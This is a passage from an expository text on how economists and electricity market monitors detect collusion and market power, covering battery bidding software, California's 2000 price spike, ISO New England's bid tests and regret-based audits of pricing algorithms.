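Bid timing became more synchronized among batteries with the same provider, especially within a region. The correlation between these batteries' bid levels hardly changed within a region but fell across regions, so the gap between same-region and different-region pairs widened by 0.045. Eschenbaum interprets this as a relative increase in synchronization, reasoning that the different-region pairs show what would otherwise have happened.

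Neither pattern is evidence of coordination, because a provider that served each owner's interests perfectly would also produce similar bids, and better information could make those bids more similar. After the reform, expensive offers in the early evening tracked the region's shortage or surplus of stored energy more closely, as one would expect from better adaptation.

### What stored energy is worth

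To judge whether a battery's owner is withholding energy, an observer has to know what that energy could earn later. Suppose a battery holds one megawatt-hour, which its owner can sell at six, seven or eight o'clock. At eight the price will be $120 or $240, with equal probability, so energy kept until then is worth $180 on average. At seven the price will be $150 or $250, again with equal probability. The owner should sell at $250 but wait if the price is $150, because waiting is worth $180 on average. Energy kept until seven is therefore worth (250 + 180)/2 = $215, so an owner who refuses $200 at six is acting sensibly, even though selling would cost almost nothing.

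The general rule is a value function, which economists solve backwards from the end of the day:

value of stored energy now = highest possible (profit now + expected value of the energy left for later)

Eschenbaum estimated a value function for each battery and updated it every week using the previous 90 days of data. The function depends on the time, the price, how much energy the battery holds, how much the region's other batteries hold, and the demand left over after solar and wind. It gives the opportunity cost of selling now, which plays the same role as the landlord's cost in the rent study.

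### Running the auction again with different bids

The market operator chooses offers and sets prices using published rules, and Eschenbaum had a program that reproduces those rules. Given the original bids, the program calculated prices that were typically within 5 cents per megawatt-hour of the official ones. It can therefore show what would have happened if one battery had bid differently and everyone else had bid the same.

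A first set of these reruns checked how often a change in a battery's bids would have earned its owner more, after allowing for the value of the energy used. For changes within the energy market, the answer was at least one profitable change worth over $1 in 21.7 percent of sampled cases before the reform and 8.8 percent after it. The share with a missed gain of more than $100 fell from 13.0 to 0.9 percent. (Amounts in this market are in Australian dollars.)

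Eschenbaum takes the fall as a sign that the new information made battery bidding more efficient, but some of it may come from better measurement. Before the reform, Eschenbaum had to estimate each battery's stored energy from its charging and discharging. After the reform, Eschenbaum could correct the estimate daily with the published figures. An error in that estimate can make a sensible bid look like a missed opportunity. The pre-reform data also cover only three months, so the two periods differ in season as well as information.

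The conduct test uses a narrower set of changes. Many batteries offered energy at prices just above the auction's clearing price, so it went unsold. Eschenbaum lowered the price of 10, 25 or 50 percent of this energy to the clearing price and ran the auction again.

Suppose battery A sells 10 megawatt-hours at $200 and offers another 10 slightly above that price. Its stored energy is worth $180 per megawatt-hour. If A also sells the second 10, the price falls to $195. A earns 10 × (195 − 180) = $150 on the extra energy and loses 10 × 5 = $50 on what it was already selling, so it gains $100. Battery B, which has a different owner but the same software, sells 25 megawatt-hours and loses 25 × 5 = $125.

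If the software served only A's owner, it should have made the change. The conduct parameter λ is the weight it places on the profits of other owners who use the same provider. A bid makes sense at a given λ if

owner's gain + λ × effect on the other owners ≤ 0

For every possible λ, Eschenbaum squared the gains that remained unexplained, averaged the squares, and looked for the λ with the lowest average. In the example, the unexplained gain is 100 − 125λ until λ reaches 0.8, and zero from there upwards. Its square is 10,000 at λ = 0 and about 1,400 at λ = 0.5.

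The final test used 49,481 changes to the bids of 19 batteries between 4 pm and 10 pm. Eschenbaum estimated λ separately for different levels of the provider's share of the battery capacity offered close to the clearing price. Where the share was between about 30 and 70 percent, the estimates for both Tesla and Fluence were mostly 1 and always above 0.75. At lower shares, adding other owners' profits hardly improved the fit, although Eschenbaum calculates that the sample was large enough to detect an improvement. Above 70 percent, a single owner usually held most of the provider's capacity, so there were too few cases to test.

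An estimate of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. Selling more energy nearly always lowers the price and so hurts other sellers. A larger λ therefore accounts for more of the unexplained gains, which pushes the estimate towards 1 even if the software ignores other owners and holds energy back for some unrelated reason. Eschenbaum therefore relies on how much the fit improves. But including other sellers' losses might improve the fit whichever sellers were chosen, so the result needs a comparison group.

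### Other reasons for holding energy back

To provide that comparison, Eschenbaum built placebo coalitions to stand in for the batteries that shared a provider. Each was a group of batteries with other providers and other owners, also bidding near the clearing price in the same region at the same moment. Eschenbaum matched them to the real group in number and capacity, so that a price cut would hurt them about as much. None of the 500 placebo coalitions improved the fit as much as the real group did. If the software had simply been avoiding low prices, perhaps because an owner also had power stations or contracts that gained from high prices, the placebo coalitions should have improved the fit about as much.

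Eschenbaum also checked whether the result came from hindsight, since the test values each change at the prices that actually occurred, which were not available to the software when it bid. Hindsight should have made the result strongest for bids made long before the auction, but it was strongest for bids revised in the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are accurate, and vanished for bids made more than an hour ahead. The method also gave the right answer in a case where the answer was known. An owner should count the profits of its other batteries in full, and the method gave those batteries a weight of about 1.

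An owner might also have costs that the observer can't see, such as battery wear. Eschenbaum calculated how large a hidden cost per megawatt-hour would have to be to explain the unsold energy as well as coordination does. The benchmark for comparison was $11, the most that the estimated value of stored energy moved when the numerical settings changed. For Tesla, the required costs were $16 and $59 in two ranges of provider share, and in the other two no cost was large enough. For Fluence, they were $8, $11, $15 and $28. The paper concludes that hidden costs would have to exceed the benchmark in every range, but the $8 figure, for Fluence's 30 to 40 percent range, is below it.

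A mistake built into one provider's software would be harder to rule out. If the software overestimated evening prices, all the provider's clients would hold back energy at the same time, and their offers would often be close to the clearing price together. Losses to the provider's other clients might then fit the missed gains better than losses to a placebo group, even though the software gave the other clients no weight. A constant hidden cost wouldn't capture a mistake whose size changed with conditions.

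For each case in the range where the test found coordination, Eschenbaum took the change that would have earned the owner the most and multiplied the resulting fall in price by the region's demand. The median fall was $1.28 per megawatt-hour, and the cost to consumers was about $5.5 million over a year.

This calculation changes one battery's bids and holds its rivals' bids fixed, so it does not solve for a new equilibrium. Eschenbaum considers the figure conservative, because prices would fall further if all the provider's clients stopped holding back at once. But the figure could also be too high, because it adds up price cuts from separate five-minute auctions. A battery that sold more at six o'clock would have less to sell at seven, and higher prices then would offset some of the saving.

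### How far each design can go

| | Apartments | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Change in conditions | Recession, then recovery | New public data on stored energy |
| Conduct before adoption | Observed for many buildings | Not observed |
| Cost of a sale | Inferred from rents and estimated demand | Estimated from the value of selling later |
| Effect of a different price or bid | Predicted from tenants' estimated choices | Recalculated with the auction's rules |
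| Estimate of harm | Difference between markups at actual rents | One battery's bids change and the rest stay fixed |

The rent study can follow landlords as they adopt the software and as economic conditions change, so it can show how the software changed their response to those conditions. But if its estimates of tenant demand are wrong, both markups and all the implied costs are wrong too. The battery study barely has this problem, because the auction rules determine what each bid would have earned. However, bidding software was already widespread when its data begin, so it can't compare a battery's conduct before and after adoption. Its conclusions also depend on forecasts of the value of energy an hour ahead.

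Both tests measure coordination over the whole period studied, after allowing for what a self-interested competitor would have done in each set of conditions. The main rent test treats 2009 to 2017 as one period, combining the end of the recession with the recovery, and the battery test combines auctions from before and after the reform. Neither test therefore shows whether the software's objective changed when conditions did.

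These studies also judge the users of a program as a group. Ownership of apartment buildings in Seattle scored only 61 on a concentration index where a monopoly scores 10,000. When Calder-Wang and Kim counted all users of the same software as one owner, the score rose to 2,796. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A conduct test can show that pricing across such a group resembles a single firm's, but an individual landlord may have rejected the software's recommendations, and a battery owner may not know who else uses the same provider.

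RealPage says its program estimates how sensitive renters are to price, but it is not publicly known whether the program uses the sensitivity that one landlord faces or the lower sensitivity that all its customers face together. Using the single-landlord figure would lead to competitive rents, while using the combined figure would lead to rents that maximize the landlords' joint profit. An authority with the power to demand the code could check which one the program uses.

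## How electricity market monitors judge bids when costs change

In electricity markets, outsiders can estimate a seller's costs fairly closely without seeing its accounts or code. Engineers know how much gas each power plant burns per unit of electricity, gas has a public price, and many American plants report their output every hour. Economists and market monitors use this information to estimate what a seller with no influence over the price would have done. A dispute about California's prices in 2000 shows how such a baseline performs when several conditions change at once.

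### California's prices in 2000

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. The state's three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies, which then offered power in daily auctions. The average price rose from $23.52 per megawatt-hour in June 1999 to $120.20 in June 2000.

Prices would have risen even with perfect competition. Natural gas cost more, demand had grown, and neighbouring states were sending less power. Plants around Los Angeles also needed permits to emit nitrogen oxides, and the price of these permits rose from $1 or $2 a pound in early 2000 to about $35 by late August.

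In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Joskow and Kahn estimated how much of the increase these changes explain. They ranked the available plants by cost per megawatt-hour and reduced the capacity of most of them to allow for typical breakdowns. They then divided each month into 100 levels of demand and found the most expensive plant needed at each level. That plant's cost is the competitive price, because a seller too small to affect the price (a price taker) runs every plant that costs less than the price.

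High prices also attract imports, so Joskow and Kahn assumed that fewer imports would have arrived at competitive prices. In their formula, halving the price reduces imports by about a fifth.

*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) used a similar method with confidential data from the grid operator. It calculated a competitive price for every hour, averaging over 100 random patterns of plant breakdowns. The table gives average prices in dollars per megawatt-hour. Joskow and Kahn's estimates are ranges because they depend on the price of permits.

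| 2000 | Actual price | Competitive price, Joskow and Kahn | Competitive price, Borenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 47.23 | 55.11–64.66 | 40.43 |
| June | 120.20 | 64.84–74.99 | 53.59 |
| July | 105.72 | 58.62–66.72 | 59.37 |
| August | 166.24 | 86.96–105.15 | 76.19 |
| September | 114.87 | 74.08–88.96 | 76.86 |

The two teams disagree about whether prices in May were too high. Their estimates for June differ by up to $21, but the June price was at least $45 above all of them, so it was too high whichever estimate is used.

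If imports had stayed at their August 1999 level, Joskow and Kahn's competitive price for August 2000 would have been $29 to $37 lower. They treated the fall in imports as a change in conditions, but noted that companies controlling plants outside California might also have gained by holding power back. If those companies did, the baseline is too high and misses some of the conduct it should detect.

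Borenstein and colleagues also divided up the increase in what buyers paid between June and October:

| Billions of dollars | 1999 | 2000 | Share of increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production cost under competition | 0.95 | 2.43 | 21% |
| Sellers' profit under competition | 0.71 | 2.10 | 20% |
| Excess over competitive payments | 0.38 | 4.45 | 59% |
| Total | 2.04 | 8.98 | |

Changed conditions therefore account for 41 percent of the increase. Borenstein and colleagues attribute the rest to market power, the ability to raise the price by offering less electricity or asking more for it. They acknowledge that the share they attribute to market power also includes the effects of confusion and bad judgement.

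The excess grew more than tenfold, but this does not mean that sellers changed their policies. Borenstein and colleagues found that, at a given level of demand on California's gas plants, sellers' percentage margins in 2000 were about the same as in the two previous years. High demand had become more common. Average late-summer demand on these plants rose from 5,690 megawatts in 1999 to 10,007 in 2000, largely because imports had fallen.

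Higher demand makes it more profitable to withhold power, even for a company acting alone. In an example from Joskow and Kahn, a company has 3,000 megawatts of plants that cost $55 per megawatt-hour to run, and the price is $60. If it shuts down half of them, it gives up $7,500 an hour in profit. When demand is high, the shutdown might raise the price by $36, so the remaining plants earn $54,000 more an hour. At lower demand, it might raise the price by only $3, so they earn $4,500 more, which is less than the company gave up.

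### Honest reasons for an idle plant

Hogan and Harvey (2001) challenged Joskow and Kahn's analysis in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding*. Rajaraman and Alvarado (2002), who discussed their paper with Hogan and Harvey, set out the objection in detail in *(Dis)Proving Market Power*. Simulations like Joskow and Kahn's usually treat each hour separately. They leave out limits on how fast plants can change output, the cost of starting them, the link between the markets for energy and reserves, the complicated planning of hydroelectric output, transmission limits, and sellers' uncertainty about demand and prices. Any of these omissions could make the simulated price too low.

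Rajaraman and Alvarado give the example of a plant that can produce up to 100 megawatts. The first 50 cost $20 per megawatt-hour and the rest cost $45. The plant can change its output by at most 30 megawatts an hour. The price of electricity is $35 in one hour and $70 in the next. An hourly simulation has the plant produce 50 megawatts and then 100, but starting from 50 it can reach only 80. An observer who trusted the simulation would accuse the owner of withholding 20 megawatts.

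An owner who foresaw the $70 price would have produced 70 megawatts in the first hour. The extra 20 megawatts would have lost $10 each, but they would have let the owner produce another 20 an hour later at a gain of $25 each. The missing 20 megawatts may therefore reflect a poor forecast.

Start-up costs can also explain idle plants. Suppose a 100-megawatt plant costs $20,000 to start and $60 per megawatt-hour to run, and its owner expects to run it at full output for four hours. Spread over 400 megawatt-hours, the start-up cost adds $50 per megawatt-hour, so the owner should leave the plant off unless they expect the price to average at least $110. In an hourly simulation that counts only running costs, the plant would run at a price of $61.

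The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* raises the related objection that if prices never exceeded the running cost of the most expensive plant, that plant could never recover its construction cost, and nobody would build it. Joskow and Kahn accept that scarcity can push even competitive prices above running costs when every plant is at full capacity. An observer therefore has to check whether plants were producing all they could.

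Rajaraman and Alvarado propose judging one plant at a time. The observer calculates how an owner who could not influence market prices would have run the plant at the actual prices, given all its physical limits and only the forecasts available at the time. Calculating this reference policy requires data only on the suspect's plants. The method cannot detect an owner who falsely reports a breakdown, so Rajaraman and Alvarado would also examine whether the owner stood to gain from higher prices.

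### Joskow and Kahn's reply

In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, Joskow and Kahn (2001) accepted some of the criticisms and changed nine parts of their calculation. For example, they cut the extra demand they had added for reserves from 10 percent to 3 percent and allowed more hydroelectric power at peak times. They also included payments for reserves in their measure of market prices. The revised calculation gave a wider gap between actual and competitive prices in every month, up from $57 to $90 in June and from $44 to $99 in August.

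The revision also shows how much the baseline depends on judgement. The estimated competitive price for August fell from $122 to $81, and the 2002 version put it between $87 and $105. All these estimates are well below the actual price, but they differ enough to change any calculation of how much sellers overcharged.

Hogan and Harvey pointed to a plant that lost money on 17 June after start-up and other fixed running costs. Joskow and Kahn replied that it was the only case in 660 in their June sample where a plant ran at a loss over a full day. They argued that owners who found demand so hard to forecast would often have started plants that then lost money. This is a good argument against random mistakes but a weaker one against caution, because a cautious owner errs mainly by leaving plants off.

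Borenstein and colleagues estimated total start-up costs at about $39 million over the period they studied, less than 1 percent of the excess they found. They also checked their method in the two winters, when plentiful supply should leave sellers little power over the price. The average excess was under 2 percent of payments in each winter and not significantly different from zero. With this check they could have detected a missing cost that applied all year, but not a constraint that matters only when supplies are tight.

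The estimated excess for the whole period is $5.55 billion, with a standard error of $1.19 billion. The standard error accounts only for the randomness of plant breakdowns, not for anything the model may leave out.

Joskow and Kahn's strongest evidence is how much plants produced in June 2000, during hours when prices were so high that nearly every gas plant should have been running. In southern California, three of the four large companies left more capacity idle than reserves and normal breakdown rates could explain. The fourth, Duke, produced proportionally more and reported fewer breakdowns. It appears to have sold about 90 percent of its potential output in advance, so it had little to gain from a higher price.

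Duke faced the same demand and the same uncertain market, so those conditions alone cannot explain why the others produced less, but its plants may have been more reliable. Joskow and Kahn concede they cannot prove that any particular plant was idle for strategic reasons. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy power at these prices, funded their research.

### Three benchmarks for the same prices

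Puller's *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* avoided two of the objections through its choice of data. It used only the hour from 5 to 6 pm, when demand has usually been high since late morning and plants have had time to reach full output. It also counted only plants that were already running, so their owners had already paid to start them. The method therefore misses power that a company withholds by never starting a plant.

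In about 38 percent of cases, a company had spare capacity in a running plant even though the price was more than $10 above that plant's cost. To find out what kind of conduct this reflected, Puller calculated three prices for each day. The competitive price is the one that would result if all five companies acted as price takers. The joint-monopoly price maximizes their combined profit. The Cournot price is the one that results in the Nash equilibrium when companies choose how much to produce, as in the earlier two-firm market.

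From April 1998 to November 2000, actual prices averaged $16.22 above the competitive price and $52.03 below the joint-monopoly price. They averaged $3.28 above the Cournot price, a difference that is not statistically significant. Between June and August 2000, they were significantly above the Cournot price but still far below the joint-monopoly price. Puller concludes that higher costs and changed demand raised prices in 2000 more than any change in conduct did.

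How collusive the companies look depends on which of these prices is the baseline. Puller's averages give a collusion index of about 0.06 if zero represents the Cournot price, and 0.24 if it represents the price-taking price. Researchers usually judge pricing programs by a one-period standard, which here is the Cournot price, and the California companies come close to meeting it.

American electricity law sets a different standard, requiring wholesale prices to be "just and reasonable". When the market opened, federal regulators were letting companies that could show they lacked market power charge market prices. A company that raises prices on its own, without colluding, can therefore still be a problem, so monitors use price-taking conduct as the reference.

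### Reference levels and two tests

Market monitors have to judge individual bids, often before the auction sets a price, whereas the California studies judged a whole market months later. ISO New England runs the grid and the electricity markets in six north-eastern states. Its *Market Monitoring, Reporting and Market Power Mitigation* (2025) contains the rules that took effect on 28 February 2025. An internal monitor reviews bidding in real time, and an external monitor checks the quality of that work.

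The monitor compares each bid with a reference level, an estimate of what the plant would bid if it faced competition. Under the rules, this level is based on the plant's own accepted bids, past prices at its location, or its estimated operating cost.

A reference level based on accepted bids is easy to calculate, but a seller can push it up. Suppose the monitor allows bids up to $25 above the reference level and resets that level each month to the average accepted bid. A seller that always bids $20 above the current level, and whose bids are always accepted, will be bidding $100 above the original level in the fifth month without having broken the limit. A seller cannot push up a level based on costs in this way, and the New England rules list circumstances in which a cost-based level replaces the others.

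For ordinary energy bids, the monitor intervenes only if a bid fails two tests:

1. In the conduct test, the monitor checks whether the bid exceeds the reference level by more than a set threshold.
2. In the impact test, the monitor clears the market again with the reference level in place of the bid, and checks whether the price falls by more than another threshold.

Structural tests identify sellers that may have market power, such as a pivotal supplier, whose plants are needed to meet demand no matter what other sellers offer. Bids get stricter treatment when the operator has to call on a plant to keep the grid reliable, because failing the conduct test is then enough to trigger mitigation.

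### When the price of gas doubles

Suppose a plant burns 8 units of gas per megawatt-hour and has other running costs of $3. If gas rises from $4 to $8 a unit, the plant's cost rises from $35 to $67. Suppose also that the conduct threshold is $25 and the impact threshold is $10. (These thresholds are invented for the example.)

| Bid | Old reference level of 35 | Updated reference level of 67 |
|---|---|---|
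| 58 | passes | passes |
| 67 | fails | passes |
| 90 | fails | passes |
| 100 | fails | fails |

The plant fails the conduct test under the old reference level if it bids exactly its cost, but passes under the updated one even if it bids $23 above its cost.

Suppose the market needs 1,000 megawatts. The plant offers 200, and other sellers offer 900 at $50 and 200 at $110. If the plant bids $100, it sets the price at $100. Replacing its bid with the updated reference level lowers the price to $67, a fall of $33, so the bid fails both tests and the monitor replaces it. If the other sellers' last 200 megawatts were offered at $75 instead of $110, the plant would sell nothing at $100 and the price would be $75. Replacing the plant's bid would lower the price by only $8, so the monitor would let the bid stand.

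The impact test protects some honest sellers from an outdated reference level, but not all. If the plant bids its true cost of $67, it sets the price at $67. Clearing the market again with the old reference level of $35 gives a price of $50, which is $17 lower. The honest bid fails both tests, and the plant has to sell power for $50 that costs $67 to produce.

Rules of this kind therefore need a way to account for changes in fuel prices. New England's rules provide for fuel price adjustments and for consultation before a seller bids. They also allow mistaken interventions to be corrected, and a seller can ask to recover additional costs after the monitor has capped its bid. These later remedies matter because gas prices can change after the monitor has calculated the reference level.

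### Costs missing from the formula

A reference level that follows the price of gas is an indexed reference, so any cost change missing from its formula looks like a change in conduct. In California in August 2000, emission permits cost $35 a pound. Some gas turbines emitted more than six pounds per megawatt-hour, so permits added over $210 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. If the formula had included gas but not permits, an honest owner of one of these turbines would have appeared to be bidding hundreds of dollars too much.

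Including permits solves that problem but may create another if sellers can influence the permit price. In their 2001 reply, Joskow and Kahn presented suggestive evidence that companies had shut down cleaner steam plants and run turbines instead, which was consistent with an attempt to manipulate both the electricity and permit markets. Higher permit prices would then have helped the companies justify their high electricity prices. An index is safest when it depends on conditions that the sellers being judged cannot change.

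Bids from batteries are harder still to judge, because the monitor has to decide which future prices to use. It needs those prices to value the stored energy, as the Australian battery study did. Suppose a battery's owner can sell at six o'clock or at eight. The price at eight will be $180 because other sellers are withholding power, but it would be $120 if they competed. An honest owner will refuse $150 at six because the energy will sell for $180 at eight. The monitor should therefore value the energy at $180 when judging that owner, but at $120 when working out what the price would have been in a competitive market.

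Borenstein and colleagues faced this problem with hydroelectric dams, which also store energy. They pointed out that even an honest dam owner's bids reveal little about competitive prices, because those bids depend on future prices that others may have raised. They avoided the problem by keeping the dams' actual output in their simulation, and argued that this was more likely to understate market power than to exaggerate it.

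Under New England's rules, the benchmark for day-ahead reserve bids already includes an expected close-out component, an estimate of what it will cost to settle the seller's obligation later. A battery's reference level would need a similar forecast, and the monitor's verdict would depend on how accurate that forecast was.

The conduct test needs only a bid and a reference level, so a monitor can apply the same calculation whether a person or a program chose the bid. But a program that observes which bids the monitor replaces could learn to bid just below the threshold. In the gas example, it could bid up to $92 for electricity that costs $67 to produce. If every seller's program did the same, the market price could be $25 too high, but no bid would fail the conduct test, so the monitor would have no reason to run the impact test.

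## Testing an agent's own records for regret

Reference levels, simulations and equilibrium calculations all require the observer to work out what a compliant agent would have done. The observer can instead check whether the agent could have done better for itself in the conditions it met. Its regret is how much better it could have done. A competing seller earns as much as it can given its rivals' prices, but a cartel member passes up the profit it could make by undercutting the others. Persistent regret is therefore a sign that a seller is not competing.

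In the earlier two-seller example, with a unit cost of 2.5 and both prices at 5.5, either seller could have raised its profit from 13.5 to 13.78 by charging 5.125, so its regret is 0.28. If the observer assumes a cost of c, the regret is

(3.25 − c)²/2

which is 0.28 at a cost of 2.5 and zero at 3.25. The observer needs the seller's cost and the sales it would have made at other prices, but not the rival's costs or the equilibrium.

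### Which alternatives to compare

Let uₜ(p) be the profit a seller would have made in period t at price p, with its rivals' prices as recorded, and let pₜ be the price it charged.

- Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's record with the best single price. It is the highest average of uₜ(p) − uₜ(pₜ) that any p gives.
- Calibrated regret allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used. It is the highest average of uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ), where σ is a rule such as "charge 5.125 whenever you charged 5.5, and change nothing else".
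- Policy regret compares the record with what the seller would have earned under another policy if its rivals had reacted to it.

For the seller that always charges 5.5, the results are:

| Measure | Rival's price | Best alternative | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-in-hindsight | Stays at 5.5 | 5.125 | 0.28 |
| Calibrated | Stays at 5.5 | 5.125 | 0.28 |
| Policy | Matches the seller's | 6.25 | 0.56 |

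When a rival matches every price, a seller has zero policy regret only at the price a perfect cartel would choose, so any lower price counts as a mistake. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore reject policy regret as a test of competition. A seller that could not gain from a price cut is competing if the rival's prices stay fixed. In the earlier experiments where rivals could respond to a forced cut, the same result meant that the seller was probably colluding under threat of punishment.

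### Why the best single price is too weak a test

Calibrated regret is never lower than best-in-hindsight regret, because the rules it allows include replacing every price with the same one. Hartline and colleagues use an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2, to show why the difference matters. Each customer values each product at between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and buys the one whose value exceeds its price by more, if either is worth its price. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55.

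Suppose the second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognize customers who value both products at no more than 0.5, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns an average of 0.1780 per customer, while the best single price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.1773, so its best-in-hindsight regret is negative even though most customers face a price well above the competitive level. If it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191, so its calibrated regret is positive. The profit from recognizing low-value customers hides the collusion only when the observer compares the record with a single price.

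Calibrated regret does not penalize sellers for using such information. Hotels in a business district may all raise their prices on weekdays because they all know demand is higher then. Their prices move together, but each hotel passes the test if its weekday and weekend prices are both best replies.

The weaker measure can fail even when sellers have no private information. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) construct a market in which one seller uses a common type of learning program and the other manipulates it. Both charge more than the competitive price in a substantial share of rounds and earn more than they could by competing, yet the best-in-hindsight regret of both tends to zero. This does not happen in every market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that prices settled at the competitive level when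 two standard programs of this type ran for a million rounds, but it also proves that low best-in-hindsight regret is compatible with arbitrarily high prices.

If every seller's calibrated regret tends to zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game. In such an equilibrium, no seller can gain by changing a price, even given what that price implies about its rivals' prices. The condition must hold for every seller. Hartline and colleagues discuss a result by Arunachaleswaran and co-authors in which one seller has no calibrated regret, but its rival steers the market to high prices. An audit would pass the first seller and fail the rival, so a regulator who audited only the first would miss the problem.

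### The audit

Hartline and colleagues' 2024 audit works as follows:

1. In each round, the seller's program draws a price at random from a list of possible prices. The seller records the probability of each price, the price drawn and the resulting sales.
2. The regulator uses these records to estimate sales at the prices the program did not draw.
3. The regulator calculates the seller's calibrated regret at every plausible cost and keeps the lowest figure.
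4. The regulator adds a margin for sampling error. The seller passes if the total is no more than 2r, where r is the target regret.

Step 2 works because the program sometimes tries other prices. Suppose it charges 0.60 in a tenth of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 0.3 units each time. The regulator divides those sales by the probability of 0.1, which gives 3, and counts sales at 0.60 as zero in all other rounds. The average over all rounds is then 0.3, which matches the actual sales per round at that price. The estimate is noisy for rarely used prices because dividing by a small probability gives a few sales a large weight.

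To tell regret below r from regret above 2r with an error probability of at most α, it is enough to have

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

rounds, where k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price and m is the lowest probability the program gives to any price. With ten prices of up to 1, a target of 0.05, an error probability of 5 percent and at least a 1 percent chance of each price, T is about 6.8 billion. If each customer counts as a round, a seller with a million customers a day would need more than 18 years. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero could not pass with less than a quarter of that, because the margin for error alone would exceed 2r.

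A seller can shorten the audit by experimenting more, but random prices cost it profit. If it tries each of ten prices 1 percent of the time, a tenth of its prices are random, which can add up to 0.1 to its regret, twice the target. Cutting the chance of each price to 0.2 percent limits the added regret to 0.02 but raises T to about 167 billion. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a lot of data and suggest using it in online markets with very frequent sales.

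A seller can learn to compete much faster than a regulator can confirm that it has. According to Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, a standard program choosing among k prices can keep its expected best-in-hindsight regret below 2√(ln k/n) after n rounds, if profits lie between 0 and 1 and the program finds out what every price would have earned. With ten prices, this bound is about 0.03 after 10,000 rounds. Learning takes longer if the program sees only the profit from the price it charged.

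### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit requires the program to give every price some chance of being charged in every round, including prices that an honest seller might have good reason to avoid. The 2025 version drops this requirement and uses pessimistic regret, the highest regret consistent with the records. Since raising a price never increases sales, the regulator assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the program might have charged. If there is no lower price, the regulator assumes a sale in every round.

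Suppose a seller with a cost of 0.10 always charges 0.50 and sells in 40 percent of rounds, earning 0.16 per round. The regulator assumes the seller would have sold in every round at 0.45, earning 0.35, and would still have sold in 40 percent of rounds at 0.60, earning 0.20. The seller's pessimistic regret is therefore at least 0.19, even if its price is competitive. It does not need to try prices up to 0.26, because even selling in every round at those prices would earn at most 0.16. To lower its pessimistic regret, it has to try some prices between 0.26 and 0.50 and some above 0.50. The new version therefore makes it easier for sellers to comply, but they still have to experiment.

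Sellers may also be unwilling or unable to hand over their programs' price probabilities. The 2025 paper shows that a regulator can estimate these from the prices charged over a short period, provided the program changes its behaviour gradually. A sudden cost increase or new rule could make the program change abruptly, so the estimates could be least reliable when an observer most needs them.

### What a pass or a fail means

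Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a seller with high prices can pass if its true cost is low but a higher one is plausible, because the regulator uses the lowest regret over all plausible costs. A seller could deliberately act as if its cost were higher, but in their simulations, Q-learning programs that had been given their true costs also acted this way. They recommend investigating the market to narrow the range of plausible costs, and suggest that companies supplying pricing software could be required to record the costs their clients enter.

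Failing the audit does not prove collusion either. The Gemini sellers that kept their opening price of 3.00 would have shown very high regret, but their notes suggest they had misunderstood the market. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good learning programs are easy to get, and they see no legitimate business reason to use one that doesn't optimize.

The audit also uses only records of what a program did, so it cannot judge what the program would have done. In an example from the 2025 paper, a seller flips a coin to decide whether to run a colluding program or a competing one, and passes the audit if the coin selects the competing one. The paper argues that no method based only on such records could do better.

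Requiring low regret can conflict with rules that forbid pricing programs from exchanging information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that, for a broad class of learning programs, there are games in which low calibrated regret is impossible unless some player earns more than any single action would have earned. That player must be benefiting from a pattern in the others' behaviour, which counts as valuable information. They argue that laws enacted in California and New York in 2025, intended to suppress even implicit communication between programs, could therefore rule out programs that compete well.

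### Averaging over a change

The audit lets demand and rivals' prices change in any way from round to round, so the regulator does not have to model a recession or a new competitor. But it assumes that the seller's cost stays the same and that the price in each round affects only that round's profit.

If the cost does change, the audit can find regret where there was none. Suppose both sellers in the earlier example compete throughout. They charge 4 while their cost is 1, and 5 after it rises to 2.5 halfway through the record. The single cost that fits best is 1.75. At that cost, 4 seems too low and 5 too high, and the calibrated regret is 0.28, the same as for the sellers that charged 5.5. Testing the two halves separately gives zero regret in each.

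Averaging can also hide regret. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 2.5 always charges 5, and so does its rival. Demand is strong for half the record, and the seller sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Demand is weak for the other half, and it sells 8 − 2p + r. Its best price would have been 5.5 when demand was strong and 4.5 when it was weak, so its regret is 0.5 in each half. But calibrated regret groups periods by the price the seller charged, and the best single replacement for 5 over the whole record is 5, so the seller passes even though it charged too much whenever demand was weak.

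A long record can also dilute a recent offence. A seller that competes in the first 90 percent of rounds and charges 5.5 in the rest has an average regret of 0.028 instead of 0.28. Splitting the record at the date of the change solves all of these problems, but the regulator has to know the date, and each part needs enough data for its own test.

### Judging adaptation without assuming a stable world

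For the measure described earlier, which judges agents in the situations they actually meet, Bowling and Elelimy assume nothing about whether the environment is stable or ever returns to an earlier state. Each moment in the agent's history begins a new "world", consisting of everything that could follow from there. For each of the T worlds an agent has met, an observer compares what it could expect to earn over the next H steps under its own policy and under a modified one:

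regret = average over t of (expected reward with the modification − expected reward without it)

An agent is hindsight rational with respect to a set of modifications if this average tends to zero or below for every modification in the set. One such set is every fixed policy the agent could have followed instead. With this set, an agent that keeps an outdated policy builds up regret in each new world where another policy would do better. The observer does not need to know what changed or when.

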